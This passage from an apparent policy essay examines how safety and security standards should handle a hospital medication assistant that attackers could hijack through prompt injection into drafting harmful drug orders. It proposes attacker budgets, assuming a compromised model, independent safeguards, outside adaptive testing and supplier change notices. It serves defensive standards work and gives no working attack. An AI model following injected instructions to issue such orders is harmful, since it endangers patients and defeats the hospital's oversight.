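The second edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis. If such actions are reasonably foreseeable, it recommends a separate security analysis and refers to IEC 62443 for guidance. Other standards make similar divisions. The safety guidance in the TS 22440 series will treat security threats in general terms. CEN and CENELEC's draft leaves ordinary computer security to other standards, and it leaves the overall judgement of risk to the provider's wider risk management.

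There are good reasons for this division. A pump engineer may know little about attacks on language models, and a red teamer may not know which drugs stop a patient breathing. Attack methods also change much faster than a committee can revise a safety standard.

But both teams can miss a hazard. The safety team might record that the assistant rarely drafts a wrong dose, citing 3,000 letters without one. The security team might record that prompt injection is a medium risk and that a filter reduces it. Both entries may seem reasonable, even though neither team has asked which dose an attacker would choose or whether the pump would deliver it. The teams could avoid this by sharing a list of harmful orders. Security specialists would assume that an attacker can get the assistant to draft each one, and pharmacists and engineers would work out what would happen next.

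### Models that change without consent

A hospital that rents a hosted model can't check which version it is using. The supplier can retrain the model, change a hidden filter or move requests to a cheaper version, possibly without changing the model name the hospital sees.

ETSI deals with part of this problem. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model, from system operators, who put it to use. In this example, the model's supplier is a developer and the hospital is an operator. Operators must tell their users about a model update before making it, and developers must notify operators of security updates. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers help operators evaluate changes, for instance by offering previews or access to fixed versions.

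The hospital can't warn its pharmacists about a change unless someone tells the hospital first. ETSI requires developers to give notice of security updates, but a change meant to make the model faster or friendlier could also make it easier to hijack. A contract can partly close this gap by freezing the model version for a year, but that also stops the supplier from repairing the model, so the hospital must again choose between a tested model and a patched one.

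### Seven changes to the standards

Sources already propose parts of the changes below. The right-hand column goes beyond their wording and is an inference from the evidence about attacks.

| Change | What a source already contains | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Claims state an attacker budget | Clymer and colleagues set a budget for misuse, and CEN and CENELEC's draft has a clause on attacker knowledge | Safety claims state a budget too, with a minimum for each kind of use |
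| Hazard analysis assumes a hijacked model | Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks succeed | Safety standards require the assumption |
| Integrity levels go to independent safeguards | ISO/IEC covers conventional safety functions around AI | The model gets no credit for preventing severe harm |
| Outsiders run adaptive tests | ETSI recommends independent testers | Outside testing becomes mandatory, with attacks designed for the system |
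| Evidence has an expiry date | ETSI recommends new tests after major updates | Results expire even if the system hasn't changed |
| Suppliers give notice of changes | ETSI requires notice of security updates | Notice covers every change to the model, its filters and its settings |
| Suppliers declare excluded uses | ETSI recommends telling users about prohibited uses | The declaration becomes mandatory and gives reasons |

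Stating an attacker budget takes little work in itself. Someone has to write down the attacker's access, time, skill and number of attempts, then review them each year. The main objection is that a supplier would choose a weak attacker and advertise the good result, so the standard should set a minimum. For any assistant that reads strangers' letters, it should assume that the attacker has at least an account with the same model supplier, every published attack and enough time to adapt those attacks. Setting this minimum would still take judgement, but regulators could debate it in public.

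If hazard analysis has to assume the model has been hijacked, manufacturers will need more safeguards, and some products won't reach the market. Developers could fairly complain that the analysis would treat a model that resists nearly every attack the same as one that fails against most of them. The better model should get credit for causing fewer interruptions and sending fewer bad drafts to the pharmacist, but not for limiting the worst outcome, because one new attack could remove that protection at every hospital at once.

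The same assumption implies that the integrity level should be assigned to the safeguard. Engineers would grade the pump limit and the comparison software, and assume that the model could issue an order they need to stop at any moment. A safeguard graded for one demand a year would need a new assessment. Independent sensors and extra testing would cost money, and the sensors would need maintenance. The strongest objection is that companies will build the safeguards that are easiest to certify. A maximum rate is simple to test but can't detect an unnecessary sedative, so a high grade for the pump could distract from that danger. The certificate should therefore name the harmful orders that the safeguard doesn't catch.

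Testing by outsiders is expensive. One round by ten teams, each working 40 hours at £150 an hour, costs £60,000. Repeating it for monthly updates would cost £720,000 a year, which would push small suppliers out of the market. There may also be too few skilled testers. Suppliers could share the cost of one thorough test of the underlying model. Each product would still need a smaller test, because attackers exploit the tools and documents of a particular product. If the safety case doesn't rely on the model's resistance to attack, the testers can spend most of their time trying to get harmful orders past the safeguards.

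Test results should carry an expiry date as well as being tied to model updates, because attacks improve even when the model stays the same. A standard could require fresh evidence of resistance every six months. Any period is arbitrary, and switching off a useful assistant because its certificate expired could hurt patients. A gentler rule would let the hospital keep using the assistant, but staff would stop relying on the expired result and treat the model as hijackable until a new test was complete. The tests of the pump limit wouldn't expire for this reason, because they don't depend on the wording of letters.

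Giving notice of changes takes suppliers time, and they may have to keep an old version running while customers test the new one. They will object that a detailed warning about a security fix helps attackers find the flaw. The standard could allow urgent fixes without advance notice, as long as the supplier tells operators at once that something has changed and gives the details later. For ordinary changes, 30 days' notice would let the hospital run old letters through the new version and see whether the drafts differ. Notice matters less to a hospital whose safeguards would hold with any model, but a change could still double the number of drafts its pharmacists have to correct, and the hospital would want to know why.

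Declaring excluded uses could reduce suppliers' sales and deprive some patients of a helpful tool. A more likely problem is that suppliers would exclude everything. A label reading "not for medical use" protects the supplier legally but doesn't help a hospital decide whether sorting letters is safer than ordering drugs. Suppliers should therefore give a reason for each exclusion, such as the lack of an independent check on a new high-risk prescription. A hospital that wanted to proceed with an excluded use would have to identify the safeguard it had added, which a regulator could then test.

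Committees could adopt these changes at very different speeds. National bodies started commenting on the draft European cybersecurity standard in the spring of 2026. It is listed at the enquiry stage (CEN and CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), with a German consultation deadline of 15 July (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also created a temporary fast route that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. If the draft takes that route, the committee will hold the comments for the next version, which it plans to start preparing as soon as the first is published. A proposal for minimum attacker budgets might therefore miss the first edition, and suppliers could spend several years complying with a standard that lets them choose what kind of attacker to assume.
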